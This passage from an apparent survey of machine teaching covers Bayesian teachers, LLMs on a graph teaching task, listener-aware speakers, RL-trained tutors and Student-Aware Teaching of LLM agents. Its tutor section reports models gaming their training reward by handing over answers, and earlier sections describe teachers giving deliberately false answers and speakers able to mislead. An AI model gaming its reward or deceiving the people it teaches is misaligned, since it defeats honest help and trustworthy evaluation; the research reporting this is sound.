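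Each learner moves around a grid and wants to open a door of one of four colours, for which it needs the key of the same colour. Some learners see a 3-by-3 area in front of them, some a 5-by-5 area, and some the whole map. The teacher knows neither the learner's goal nor its field of view.

The teacher begins by watching the learner in a small room of 11 by 11 squares. It keeps a probability b(g, v) for each combination of a goal g and a field of view v, and after every action a it makes the update

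b(g, v) ← b(g, v) × π̂(a | g, v, m_v) / (the sum of the same product over all combinations)

The term m_v is what the learner would know about the room by now if its field of view were v. To calculate it, the teacher retraces the learner's path and works out what the learner would have seen from each square. The teacher can then interpret the same action in several ways. If a learner walks past the green key at some distance, it may not want the green door, or it may not be able to see that far.

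The teacher then has to help the learner on a much larger map, made of nine such rooms with the four keys and four doors spread among them. It can choose from a collection of demonstrations, which includes a short tour past the right key and door for each kind of learner. Other tours show three to eight of the objects, chosen at random. During a demonstration, the teacher in effect steers the learner, which sees whatever comes into its own field of view. The learner then returns to the start and acts for itself, already knowing what it saw on the tour.

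For every demonstration d and every combination of goal and view, the teacher simulates all of this and records the reward the learner would get. It averages these rewards using its belief and subtracts the cost of the demonstration:

û(d) = Σ b(g, v) R̂(g, v | d) − c(d)

The teacher picks the demonstration with the highest û. The learner's reward is at most 1, falls the longer the learner takes to open the door, and is zero if the learner never opens it. A demonstration's cost grows with its length, up to 0.6 for the tour of all eight objects.

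A teacher is safer using its whole belief about the learner's goal than acting on its most likely guess. Suppose a short tour for a learner that wants the purple door has a penalty of 0.2 and leads to a reward of 0.9 if purple is the goal, but only 0.2 if the goal is yellow. A longer tour that covers both colours has a penalty of 0.4 and leads to a reward of 0.9 either way. If the teacher is 90 percent sure of purple, the expected reward minus the penalty is 0.63 for the short tour and 0.5 for the long one, so it should show only purple. If it is 55 percent sure, purple is still its best guess, but the short tour is now worth only about 0.39, so the long one is better.

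### How much the model helped

Grislain and colleagues compared seven teachers. Two of them watched the learner and modelled it. One of these used the learner's exact decision rule as its π̂. The other assumed only that the learner was rational. It expected the learner to take close to the shortest route to its key or door once it knew the location, and to move at random while still searching. Of the other five teachers, one was all-knowing and four ignored the learner's behaviour.

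Each field of view had 400 trials, 100 for each colour of door. In every trial, all the teachers worked with the same maps and demonstrations. The table shows the average utility (the learner's reward minus the teaching cost) for teachers that had watched a full episode and for those that had seen only the learner's first ten actions.

| Teacher | 3×3 view, full episode | 3×3 view, ten actions | 5×5 view, full episode | 5×5 view, ten actions | Whole map, full episode | Whole map, ten actions |
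|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows everything about the learner | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Has the correct behaviour model | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Assumes rationality | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Gives all learners the demonstration with the best average utility | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Always shows every object | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
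| Guesses the kind of learner at random | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Picks a demonstration at random | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

After watching a full episode, the teacher with the correct behaviour model did about as well as the all-knowing teacher for learners with a limited view. The teacher that assumed the learner was rational did only slightly worse. But a full episode makes part of the inference easy, because the learner's goal is obvious once it picks up a key.

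Ten actions are often too few to reach that point, and here assuming rationality seriously hurt the teacher's results. For learners with the narrowest view, average utility fell below zero, meaning that the penalty for giving demonstrations outweighed what the learners gained. For all three kinds of learner, the teacher that assumed rationality did worse than the one that gave everyone the same demonstration. The teacher with the correct model also did less well with learners with the narrowest view, but still did better than any teacher that ignored the learner's behaviour.

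Grislain and colleagues traced one such failure. A learner with a 3-by-3 view wanted the purple door, and its exploration happened to take it towards the yellow key. The teacher that assumed rationality concluded that the learner wanted the yellow door and could see the whole room. Learners in this experiment explored by choosing moves that would reveal as much of the map as possible, rather than moving at random, so their exploration could look purposeful. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in three to each of a searching learner's possible moves (turning left, turning right or going forward) and near certainty to each step towards a visible, wanted key. Five steps that happen to lead towards the yellow key then favour the wrong explanation by about 3⁵, or 243, to 1. The teacher with the correct model could tell that a learner that saw and wanted the yellow key would have taken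 a different path.

The benefit of modelling the learner also depends on the penalty for showing too much. When Grislain and colleagues removed the penalty for demonstrations, a teacher that always showed everything did as well as an all-knowing teacher. When they raised the maximum penalty from 0.6 to 0.8, showing everything became a poor choice for every learner, and short-sighted learners needed a teacher that knew what they were missing.

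Even with a correct behaviour model, a teacher cannot tell apart learners that behave alike. In a simpler version of the experiment, based on the children's toy, 3 of 20 buttons played music. Some learners knew that there were three musical buttons, and others had no idea how many there were. Both kinds sometimes pressed the same buttons, and the teacher then assigned each kind a probability of 50 percent. The teacher's utility was the learner's reward, which was 1 if the learner then pressed a musical button, minus 0.03 for each button shown. Showing all 20 buttons would let both kinds of learner succeed, for a utility of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the teacher shows only the three musical buttons, the learner that knows there are three succeeds, while the other still presses at random and succeeds 3 times in 20. The expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.09, or about 0.49, so the teacher shows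 three buttons. This is the right decision on average, but the learner without prior knowledge gains almost nothing from it.

All these results come from an easy setting. The teacher's lists of possible goals and views always included the true ones, and the collection of demonstrations contained one made for each kind of learner.

### Which missing fact to reveal

The gridworld teacher infers what a learner wants and can see. A teacher may also have to infer what the learner doesn't know, and psychologists have designed a task that isolates this problem. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses this task to study language models.

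In the graph teaching task, a learner travels down a network of points connected by one-way links, or edges, and collects the reward at each point it visits. The learner knows all the rewards but only some of the edges, and takes the best path it knows of. The teacher sees the complete network and the path the learner took. It may then reveal one edge, after which the learner would plan again. The value of revealing edge x is

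U(x) = Σ P(T | path) × [V(T + x) − V(T)]

where T is a set of edges that the learner might know and V(T) is the reward of the best path available with that knowledge. P(T | path) comes from inverse planning: the teacher asks which gaps in the learner's knowledge would make its path the best one it could see.

A small example network has the edges S-A, S-B, A-C, A-E and B-D. The rewards are A = 3, B = 1, C = 0, E = 4 and D = 10. The learner starts at S and walks S-A-C, which earns 3 points.

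The learner must know S-A and A-C, because it used them. It can't know A-E, or it would have gone to E for a total of 7. It also can't know both S-B and B-D, or it would have taken that route for 11. This leaves three possibilities. If the teacher started with a flat prior, meaning it considered every set of known edges equally likely, each has a probability of 1/3.

| What else the learner knows | Gain from revealing A-E | Gain from revealing S-B | Gain from revealing B-D |
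|---|---|---|---|
| Neither S-B nor B-D | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| S-B only | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| B-D only | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

The best choice is A-E, which gains 4 points for certain. The path through B would gain 8, but a learner missing both of that path's edges can't use one alone. If D were worth more than 14 points, the gamble would be the better choice.

A teacher with little time might ignore what the learner knows and reveal the edge whose two ends have the largest total reward. This reward heuristic gives A-E a score of 7 and B-D a score of 11, so the teacher reveals B-D, which helps the learner only one time in three.

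The example also shows what inverse planning contributes. A teacher that notices which edges the learner used, but does not consider why it avoided the others, knows only that the learner has S-A and A-C. It treats all eight combinations of the other three edges as equally likely. Across these cases, A-E, S-B and B-D each have an average gain of exactly 1.5, so the teacher has no reason to prefer any of them. It can choose between them only by reasoning that a learner who knew a better path would have taken it.

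*Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* (2025) found that some participants taught as if they were working out what the learner knew, while others used simpler shortcuts. An extra exercise that prompted participants to think about the learner's knowledge made the first, more demanding strategy more common.

### Do language models teach this way?

Harootonian and colleagues gave the same networks to twelve language models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-3.5, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. In November 2026, three newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, led the ranking reported in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

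Each model played the teacher from scratch about 30 to 40 times. In each run it went through 40 networks (20 different ones and their mirror images) and got no feedback. The instructions told it that the learner had taken the best path it knew. Harootonian and colleagues scored each answer by dividing the U of the chosen edge by the highest U available. In the example above, A-E would score 1 and B-D would score 0.67.

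Most models scored well, often close to the maximum and in the range of the better human teachers. They also tended to do worse on the same networks as people. For seven models, scores across networks correlated with human scores at about 0.76 to 0.89. GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick showed no significant correlation.

High scores alone don't show which strategy was used, since a shortcut often gives the right answer. Harootonian and colleagues therefore fitted several formulas to each run's choices. Each formula assigned a value to every edge, and the probability of choosing an edge rose with its value as in the Boltzmann formula. The candidates included the full Bayesian formula U(x), weaker versions without inverse planning, the reward heuristic, a preference for edges lower down in the network, and methods that look for good paths without considering the learner. The researchers compared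 the formulas using a standard score that favours a close fit and penalises extra adjustable numbers.

The full Bayesian formula best described most models, while people were more evenly split between this strategy and shortcuts. A few models, including o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also more mixed from one run to the next.

The fit does not prove that the models represented what the learner knew. Harootonian and colleagues point out that a model could have learned a complicated rule that goes directly from paths and rewards to good answers. Networks designed to defeat such rules, or learners that do not choose their paths in the expected way, would be a better test. The task also provided a correct account of how the learner makes decisions, which teachers usually lack. No learner received the advice, because the score was calculated with the formula.

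The second experiment tested whether the kind of exercise that had helped people would also improve the models' teaching. Before choosing an edge, some models had to name three edges that the learner probably did not know. Others had to name three edges connected to the points with the largest rewards, and a third group had no exercise. After 15 rounds of practice, all the models taught on five more networks without the exercise. On these networks, the reward heuristic was misleading.

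People who had practised identifying the learner's missing knowledge taught better afterwards. The language models did the exercise properly, and most of the edges they named were also likely to be unknown according to the Bayesian formula, but their teaching did not reliably improve. Some taught worse than models that had not done the exercise, especially after naming high-reward edges. Some already taught worse during practice, when they chose what to teach just after naming the edges.

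There are a few possible reasons. Many of the models already scored close to the maximum, so they had little room to improve. People may take shortcuts to save effort, and the exercise makes these less tempting, but a language model may have no such effort to save. The exercise instructions also include an example in which the learner moves from point 4 to point 6, although the network has no such edge, and this error could have confused some models. Whatever the cause, models that answered questions about the learner sensibly did not always make better decisions about what to teach.

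### When the learner asks the questions

In all of these tasks, the teacher decides what the learner sees. But when a user teaches a recommendation system, the system chooses which film to ask about next, and the user can only answer. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018) studies how to teach this kind of learner.

Their main learner is a multi-armed bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success and tries to succeed as often as possible. The options have known features, so an answer about one option also changes the learner's estimates for similar ones. After each answer, the learner updates its belief and tends to choose options that might be the best given that belief.

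When there is only time for a few questions, a false answer can teach a learner better than a truthful one. Suppose a system is trying to find the word "submarine" and asks whether "lake" is relevant. Strictly speaking it isn't, but answering "no" would steer the system away from everything to do with water, while "yes" would bring its next question closer to the target. In an example from Peltola and colleagues, a learner first tries an option with a low chance of success. A truthful teacher would most likely report a failure, but the best answer is to report a success, because the learner is then more likely to try something close to the best option.

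A teacher that plans its answers chooses between "yes" and "no" with the probabilities

P(y | h, θ*) ∝ exp(β Q(h, y; θ*))

where y is the answer, h is the history of questions and answers, and θ* is the truth that the teacher knows. Q measures how good the learner's future questions will be if the teacher gives this answer. For a teacher that looks one step ahead, Q is just the expected relevance of the next question. The relevance of the current word drops out of the formula, because the learner has already asked about it and no answer can change that.

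False answers can also help learners other than bandits. Peltola and colleagues taught a program that sorts items into two classes and always asks about the item it is least sure of. With correct answers, it spent its ten questions on unhelpful items and drew the boundary between the classes badly. When the teacher deliberately mislabeled some items, the program asked about more representative ones and became more accurate. The ridge learner similarly needed a false data point because its own method would have distorted a true one. Zhu and colleagues note that teaching with false labels may raise ethical questions when the student is a person.

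A learner that knows about this strategy can learn more from each answer. Suppose there are two options, and the teacher says "yes" whenever the learner tries the better one and "no" whenever it tries the worse one. An ordinary bandit algorithm treats each answer as a noisy result and has to try both options many times. A learner that understands the teacher's intention can identify the better option after one answer, whichever option it tried.

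Peltola and colleagues simulated a teacher guiding a learner towards a target among 100 words over 30 questions, and repeated the simulation 100 times. When the teacher planned its answers, the learner found relevant words faster than with truthful random feedback, even if it didn't know that the teacher was planning. It did better still if it knew. Planning three or four steps ahead also worked better than planning one.

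However, a learner that expected planned answers did much worse when the teacher was only reporting results, because it inferred intentions the teacher didn't have. Another learner avoided this problem by considering both kinds of teacher possible and using the answers to estimate which one it had. It did about as well with each teacher as a learner that assumed the right kind from the start.

This more cautious learner also worked better with people. Ten university students and researchers each helped the system find 20 target words by saying whether the words it proposed were relevant. The system found more relevant words when it allowed for the possibility that participants might be planning their answers, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions. Nobody had told them to answer strategically; they were only asked to help the system find the word as fast as possible.

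## How does an agent choose a message for a particular listener?

A speaker can choose a message much as a teacher chooses a demonstration. It drafts several messages, predicts how the listener would respond to each, and sends the one with the best predicted effect. But a speaker has far more options than a teacher, with too many possible sentences to list, and it also has to know which words the listener understands.

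### The rational speech acts model

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed the best-known version of this idea in 2012. Their rational speech acts model describes a speaker who wants a listener to pick out a target t. Zhu, Neubig and Bisk (2021), in *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind*, give a general form of the speaker's rule, which for a simple choice between objects comes to

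P_speaker(m | t) ∝ P_listener(t | m) × P(m)

P_listener(t | m) is the probability that the listener picks t after hearing the message m. P(m) is how likely the speaker is to use m in general, so it can be lower for long or unusual phrases.

Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table, and the speaker may say one word. A listener who takes words literally picks at random among the objects that the word describes.

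| Word | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "square" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "circle" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the speaker means the blue circle, "circle" always works and "blue" works half the time. If all words are equally easy to say, the formula gives "circle" a probability of 2/3 and "blue" 1/3. The formula allows for the weaker choice because Frank and Goodman wanted to describe people, but a program can just send the best message.

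A listener can also reason about the speaker. Someone who meant the blue circle would probably have said "circle", so a listener who hears "blue" should give the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4. The speaker could then plan for a listener who reasons this way, and so on, though researchers mostly stop after one or two rounds.

The best word depends on which words the listener knows. A listener who has never learned the word "circle" can only guess, and picks the right object one time in three, so "blue", which succeeds half the time, is the better choice. If the speaker thinks the listener knows "circle" with probability p, the word succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)/3. This is more than 1/2 whenever p is above 1/4, so the speaker should say "circle" unless it is fairly sure that the listener doesn't know the word. The same calculation works when the target is bad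 for the listener, so a speaker could also use it to mislead.

### Testing drafts on a simulated listener

Early programs based on this model mostly played games like the one above, with a few objects and short messages. *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (2017) extended the model to multi-step instructions. In one example, a speaker that reasoned about its listener gave directions that still worked if the listener started facing an unexpected way.

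Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé (2023), in *Define, Evaluate, and Improve Task-Oriented Cognitive Capabilities for Instruction Generation Models*, studied programs that guide people through photographed buildings. The speaker knows the route e* that the person should take. It writes a limited number of candidate instructions and sends the one that maximises

L̂(e* | u)

where u is an instruction and L̂ is a simulated listener, which estimates how likely a person would be to walk the intended route after reading u.

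Such a speaker can fail because none of its drafts is good or because it picks the wrong one. To find out which was the bigger problem, Zhao and colleagues replaced one part at a time with a human. In one test, they added an instruction written by a person to the drafts and let the program choose. In the other, the program wrote the drafts, and people's attempts to follow them determined which was best. The programs were reasonably good at writing drafts but poor at judging which ones people could follow.

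The programs had been using the same network to write instructions and to judge them. When Zhao and colleagues had separate programs, built to follow instructions, act as listeners and do the judging, success in guiding real people rose by 11 percent, and the gap to human performance shrank by 36 percent. These simulated listeners were still unreliable because they had learned from instructions written by people, and instructions written by a program can look quite different. A speaker that always picks the draft its listener scores highest will therefore tend to pick drafts whose scores are too high.

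The speaker in *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* (2023) revises its plan for a sentence instead of writing many drafts and discarding most of them, which is inefficient. It describes one of six photos to a listener trained on only one area, such as food, vehicles or indoor scenes. These listeners found the right photo 83 percent of the time within their own area and 19 percent outside it, close to the 17 percent expected from guessing. Before speaking, the speaker checks its planned sentence with a network that predicts which photo the listener will choose. If the network predicts the wrong photo, the speaker adjusts the internal state from which it generates the sentence and tries again. For a listener trained on indoor scenes, it might describe a photo of food by mentioning the bookshelves in the background. Listeners chose the right photo more often with the adjusted sentences,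 but the speaker was given the listener's area from the start.

### Learning about the listener from its mistakes

In Zhu, Neubig and Bisk's picture game, the speaker had to describe a photo so that the listener could pick it out from nine similar ones. Each listener knew 5,000 words spread unevenly over ten languages, so one might understand mostly German and a little Greek, and another mostly Chinese. The speaker could write in all ten languages and had 50 candidate captions for each photo, but it had to find out during play which captions its listener would understand.

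The speaker's agent model was a neural network of the same design as the listeners. Ordinary training would have fitted it to an average listener. Zhu and colleagues used a form of meta-learning called MAML, which looks for starting weights that need only a few small adjustments to fit a new individual. The speaker made five such adjustments to match what the listener had done so far and then chose the message that maximised

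P̂(a* | o, m, D) × exp(−κ C(m))

where a* is the action the speaker wants, o is what both can see, and D is the record of this listener's earlier choices. C(m) is the cost of the message, and κ sets how much the cost matters. In the picture game κ was zero.

They tested the speaker on 20 new listeners, in sessions of 20 games.

| How the speaker chose its caption | Correct photo |
|---|---|
| Took the caption it found most natural | 37.38% |
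| Tested captions on the listener it had trained with | 42.83% |
| Tested captions on a model adapted to the current listener | 58.19% |
| Tested captions on the current listener itself | 91.20% |

The second row is the rational speech acts model with a fixed listener. The last row is an upper limit that no speaker could reach in practice, but it shows that the 50 captions nearly always included a good one. The adaptive speaker needed a better model of its listener. That model's predictions of the listener's choices did become more accurate during a session.

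The other test took place in a simulated household, where the speaker could name a whole task or spell out every action. If a listener goes to the microwave when told to cool a bottle of wine, the listener may not know the word "cool", and the speaker should tell it to walk to the fridge. When the penalty for long instructions was small, adaptive speakers mostly gave one action at a time. They completed more tasks with a lower penalty than speakers that chose the level of detail at random. When the penalty was highest, they mostly named the whole task, and their advantage was no longer significant.

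### Deciding whom to tell

In a team, an agent also has to decide which teammates need a message. In *ToM2C*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2021) trained teams of cameras that turn to keep moving targets in view. A camera can't see targets that are far away or behind an obstacle, but it knows where its teammates are and which way they face. From this it estimates which targets each teammate can see, then predicts which ones that teammate will follow.

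An agent's message to a teammate is its prediction of that teammate's own goals. A camera that receives messages from several others gets their predictions of which targets it will cover, so the team can avoid leaving a target uncovered.

Another network decides whether to send each message. At first it sent far too many, so Wang and colleagues compared each camera's decisions with and without its incoming messages. Where the decision hardly changed, they labelled the messages as unnecessary and trained the senders not to send them.

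With four cameras and five targets, ToM2C scored about 75, the best rival method 71, and the others about 66. A search program that could see everything scored 80. ToM2C also sent much less data than the other communicating teams, since a list of predicted goals is shorter than a full observation. Without further training, it stayed close to the search program's results with two to ten cameras and two to ten targets.

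Removing the predictions about teammates hurt the team more than removing the messages. This comparison probably overstates the value of the predictions, because the network that chose the recipients also depended on those predictions. The cameras could also model each other more easily than they could model strangers, because they all used the same network and, during training, could check their guesses against what their teammates had actually seen and chosen.

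In a navigation task with seven agents, ToM2C came second to a method in which a central coordinator collected every agent's observations and assigned the goals. Agents have less need to guess what the others are thinking when one agent can see everything and give orders.

### Training a speaker on predicted reactions

A speaker can also use its listener model during training, so it no longer has to test drafts in conversation. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tried this in *I Cast Detect Thoughts* with the game Dungeons & Dragons, in which a Dungeon Master narrates a story and nudges the players towards its next part. For instance, "You notice some movements in the bushes" should make them roll dice to see whether their characters spot something.

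A network trained on transcripts from an online forum learned to predict which of 23 kinds of dice roll the players would make next. It was right about 71 percent of the time, compared with about 76 percent for people given the same text. A Dungeon Master model then learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the network's prediction matched the intended roll and 0 otherwise.

Training with the reward produced 40 percent more messages that guided players to the intended action, with a network a quarter the size of the one trained without it, but the writing was less fluent. The best version wrote about three times as many messages that were fluent, fitted the story and achieved their purpose as a model trained only to imitate human Dungeon Masters. Zhou and colleagues tested this by asking paid annotators which roll they thought a player would make, and nobody played the game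 with the model.

### Tutors that learn from their students' results

Language-model tutors now learn in a similar way, through whole conversations with a simulated student. The natural reward is how well the student does afterwards, but how one measures this matters a great deal. TutorRL (2025) tested the student on the problem the student and tutor had just discussed, with the conversation still in view. The easiest way for the tutor to earn a reward was to give away the answer, so the designers had to add a penalty for doing so and balance it against the reward.

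Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test. Their tutor, EDUARDO, helps a small language model with a maths problem over at most 22 turns. The student then tries a new version of the problem, with different numbers or a different story. It can see what it wrote itself during the lesson, but not what the tutor wrote. The tutor's reward is based on

gain = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

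where each p is the share of correct answers in 16 attempts at the new problem. A student that goes from 40 to 55 percent has a gain of 0.25. If another language model judges that the tutor said something false or handed over the solution, the tutor gets a fixed penalty instead.

The new test alone did not stop tutors from giving away answers. A tutor trained without the penalty gave away the solution in 61 percent of conversations, compared with 31 percent for one trained with it, and the students' gains were almost the same, 0.23 and 0.25. The simulated student improved about as much when it copied a solution into its own notes as when it worked one out, so the test did not reward the tutor for withholding solutions. Macina and colleagues based the test on research showing that people retain more of what they produce themselves than what they only read. Their simulated student shows no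 such difference, so it is a doubtful stand-in for a person in this respect.

The training changed how the tutors taught. After it, the largest version asked students to justify an answer in 22 percent of its moves, up from 9 percent, and supplied answers in 2 percent, down from 16 percent. The tutor also stopped asking students to work on their own. Independent work helps students over several problems, but every training conversation ended after one.

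How well a tutor learns also depends on the quality of the simulated student. In a chess experiment, *StudentSim* (2026) compared two sources of reward for a tutor: a simulator trained to behave like real students, and GPT-5.4, a stronger model, instructed to play a student. People rated the tutor that learned from the trained simulator highest. The tutor that learned from GPT-5.4 made more serious factual errors and was less accurate than a tutor with no reinforcement learning. *PEARL* (2026) gives its simulated students adjustable levels of knowledge and learning ability, and rewards the tutor for correctness, teaching process and emotional support. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that such detailed rewards are easier to learn from but also easier to game, while students' later results are closer to what matters but noisier.

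The system in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses which practice problem a student should see next. It uses each student's earlier work and conversations with the tutor to predict how they will progress through a module, and then plans the sequence of problems. The survey describes the system's main test, a five-month randomised trial in high schools. Students who got an adaptive sequence did better on a final exam without AI help than students who got a fixed one. This is some evidence for modelling students to choose their exercises, but not necessarily for modelling them to choose a tutor's words.

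### Student-Aware Teaching

*Teaching the Harness* (Liu and Wu, 2026) introduces Student-Aware Teaching, a method in which the teacher writes down its assessment of the student, something EDUARDO never does. The paper compares this teacher with a similar one that writes no assessment.

The student is a language model working through a harness, the software that gives it tools, carries out its actions and limits how many it may take. In the main experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 taught DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheaper model. The harness allowed ten steps per task, cut each tool's output to 400 characters and kept only the six latest messages in view. The teacher could only write skills, which are procedures of up to 900 characters that the harness shows to the student as advice. It could not change the model or the harness.

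Good advice for one student can be bad for another. A student that loses track of its work should check every step, but the same advice would make a student that already checks too much run out of steps.

In each round of teaching, the student first attempts a batch of tasks, and the teacher updates a profile of the student's failures and its success rate on each kind of task. The teacher also keeps hypotheses about why the student fails, each with a confidence level and the evidence for it. Suppose the student fails to restock every inventory item that is running low. It may have misread the task, overlooked an item or run out of steps.

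The teacher can test such hypotheses with probes, which are versions of a task that differ in one property, such as the number of items. If the student succeeds with a few items and fails with many, the step limit is a likely cause of the failures. The teacher then writes up to three candidate skills.

Each candidate has to pass an admission test. The student attempts between one and four matching tasks with the skill and again without any skills, and the teacher calculates

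Û(s) = average of (success with skill s − success without it)

where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The skill enters the library only if Û is above zero.

In the clearest example, which used a smaller pair of models, Qwen3-14B taught Qwen3-8B. After the student twice ran out of steps on inventory tasks, a probe showed that it could handle two items but not five. The teacher then wrote a skill that begins by requesting the whole stock list at once. In the admission test, the student succeeded on three of four tasks with the skill and on none without it, so Û was 0.75. A second teacher, which had no model of the learner, advised checking the items one by one. In the final test, students succeeded on 92 percent of inventory tasks with the first teacher's skills, 0 percent with the second teacher's, and 8 percent with no teaching.

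Liu and Wu ran the main experiment four times. The comparison teacher also learned from its student's failures and had to pass the same admission tests, but it kept no learner model and ran no probes. Each figure is the percentage of 120 attempts that succeeded, with two attempts at each of 60 new tasks.

| Run | Untaught | Teacher without learner model | Student-Aware Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
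| 1 | 79.17 | 75.83 | 85.83 |
| 2 | 77.50 | 85.00 | 87.50 |
| 3 | 70.83 | 86.67 | 87.50 |
| 4 | 72.50 | 76.67 | 85.00 |
| Average | 75.00 | 81.04 | 86.46 |
| Standard deviation | 3.97 | 5.58 | 1.25 |

Student-Aware Teaching came first in every run, but its lead varied a lot. It led by one success out of 120 in run 3 and by three in run 2. Most of the average difference comes from runs 1 and 4, in which the other teacher did little good or even some harm. The learner model may therefore help mainly by making bad teaching less likely.

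Student-Aware Teaching helped most when the student had to cover many files or items within the step limit. On inventory tasks, the student succeeded 86 percent of the time with Student-Aware Teaching and 76 percent with the other teacher. On arithmetic problems, where the student mostly needed the right formula, it did 2 points better with the other teacher.

### Did the learner model make the difference?

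The teacher with a learner model also had more evidence, since the probes gave it extra attempts to learn from. Liu and Wu therefore repeated run 2 without some parts. Removing either the more detailed probes or the hypotheses lowered success from 87.5 to 83.3 percent. Removing the hypotheses also made the teacher much worse at predicting which tasks the student could do. These were single runs, and the differences are no larger than those between some of the runs in the table.

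A stronger test was to give the teacher a false profile of the student that it could not revise. One profile described DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a leading model that hardly needed to worry about step limits, and the other as a tiny model that needed help with everything. Together the teachers wrote 48 candidate skills, and none passed the admission test. The students succeeded 75.0 and 79.2 percent of the time, about the same as with no teaching. So a badly wrong model of the student made the teaching useless, but the admission test kept the resulting skills from doing damage. The profiles were extreme, though, and a slightly wrong one might produce skills that pass the admission test and still aren't very good. The admission test can also be lenient. Of the 12 skills from Student-Aware Teaching whose full text Liu and Wu examined, eight were admitted on the basis of a single task.

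If the lessons are tailored to one student, they should help another less. Claude Sonnet 5 also taught Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the two students then exchanged libraries.

| Student | No skills | Own library | Other student's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.5% | 93.3% | 90.0% |

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the difference between the two libraries was 10 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.5 to 18.3. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it was 3.3 points, and the lower end of the interval was zero. Both students did somewhat better with the wrong library than with none, so some of the advice helped both. The teacher without a learner model also found useful general advice. For example, it noticed that some files did not end with a line break, so joining them could run two numbers together.

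### Where modelling the student did not help

The benefit depended heavily on the student.

| Student | Untaught | Teacher without learner model | Student-Aware Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.7% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, first run | 16.7% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, taught by Qwen3-14B | 38.3% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.9% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.5% | 92.5% | 91.7% |

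The smallest models could not carry out the procedures, even when the procedures matched their weaknesses well. The strongest models had little left to learn, and general advice worked just as well for them. With GPT-5.4 mini, the learner model improved the teacher's predictions in two of three runs but did not improve the student's results. Similarly, in the graph teaching task, language models that correctly identified the gaps in a learner's knowledge did not teach any better as a result.

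A good skill library helps only if the student uses it. After the teaching, Liu and Wu compared ways of delivering the skills. When Qwen3-8B could choose skills from a menu, it chose none in 120 attempts and gained nothing, but when the harness chose for it, its success rate rose by 15 points. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, gained 8.3 points when it chose its own skills and lost 14.2 when it received the whole library at once.

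## How does an agent steer a partner when it does not know how that partner changes?

Most of the teachers described so far began with a theory of how the learner would change. Suppose a driver meets the same self-driving car every morning, and one day the car brakes for no apparent reason. The next day the driver may follow it more cautiously or overtake it. If the car knew the driver's exact learning rule, it could calculate this effect in advance, as Foerster and colleagues' agent does with its opponent. Since it doesn't, it has to learn F̂, its prediction of how an experience changes the other agent, from their encounters.

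### LILI: learning from one encounter to the next

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, designed a method called LILI for such repeated encounters. They assume that the partner keeps to one latent strategy z during an encounter and changes it between encounters. The rule for the change is the partner's latent dynamics, f:

zᵢ₊₁ ~ f(· | zᵢ, τᵢ)

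Here i numbers the encounters, and τᵢ records only the guide's own states, actions and rewards in encounter i. The guide never observes z and doesn't know f.

LILI trains several neural networks together. One of them, an encoder, takes the record of the last encounter and outputs eight numbers that represent its prediction of the partner's next strategy. The encoder does not take zᵢ as an input, because zᵢ can usually be inferred from the record.

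Nobody can give the encoder the correct strategies to learn from, so LILI uses a decoder to judge its output. For each step of the next encounter, the decoder receives the guide's state, its action and the eight numbers, and predicts the next state and the reward. The encoder and decoder together maximise

Σᵢ Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, zᵢ), where zᵢ = Encoder(τᵢ₋₁)

If the partner's strategy affects what happens to the guide, the decoder can predict well only when the eight numbers encode the relevant facts about that strategy. Unlike LIAM, LILI needs only the guide's own experience, even during training.

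Finally, a policy chooses the guide's actions based on its state and the predicted strategy. It maximises

Σᵢ γⁱ E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, zᵢ) ]

The inner sum adds up the rewards within one encounter, and the outer sum adds those totals across encounters. The formula has no term that rewards the guide for influencing its partner.

### Why influence appears anyway

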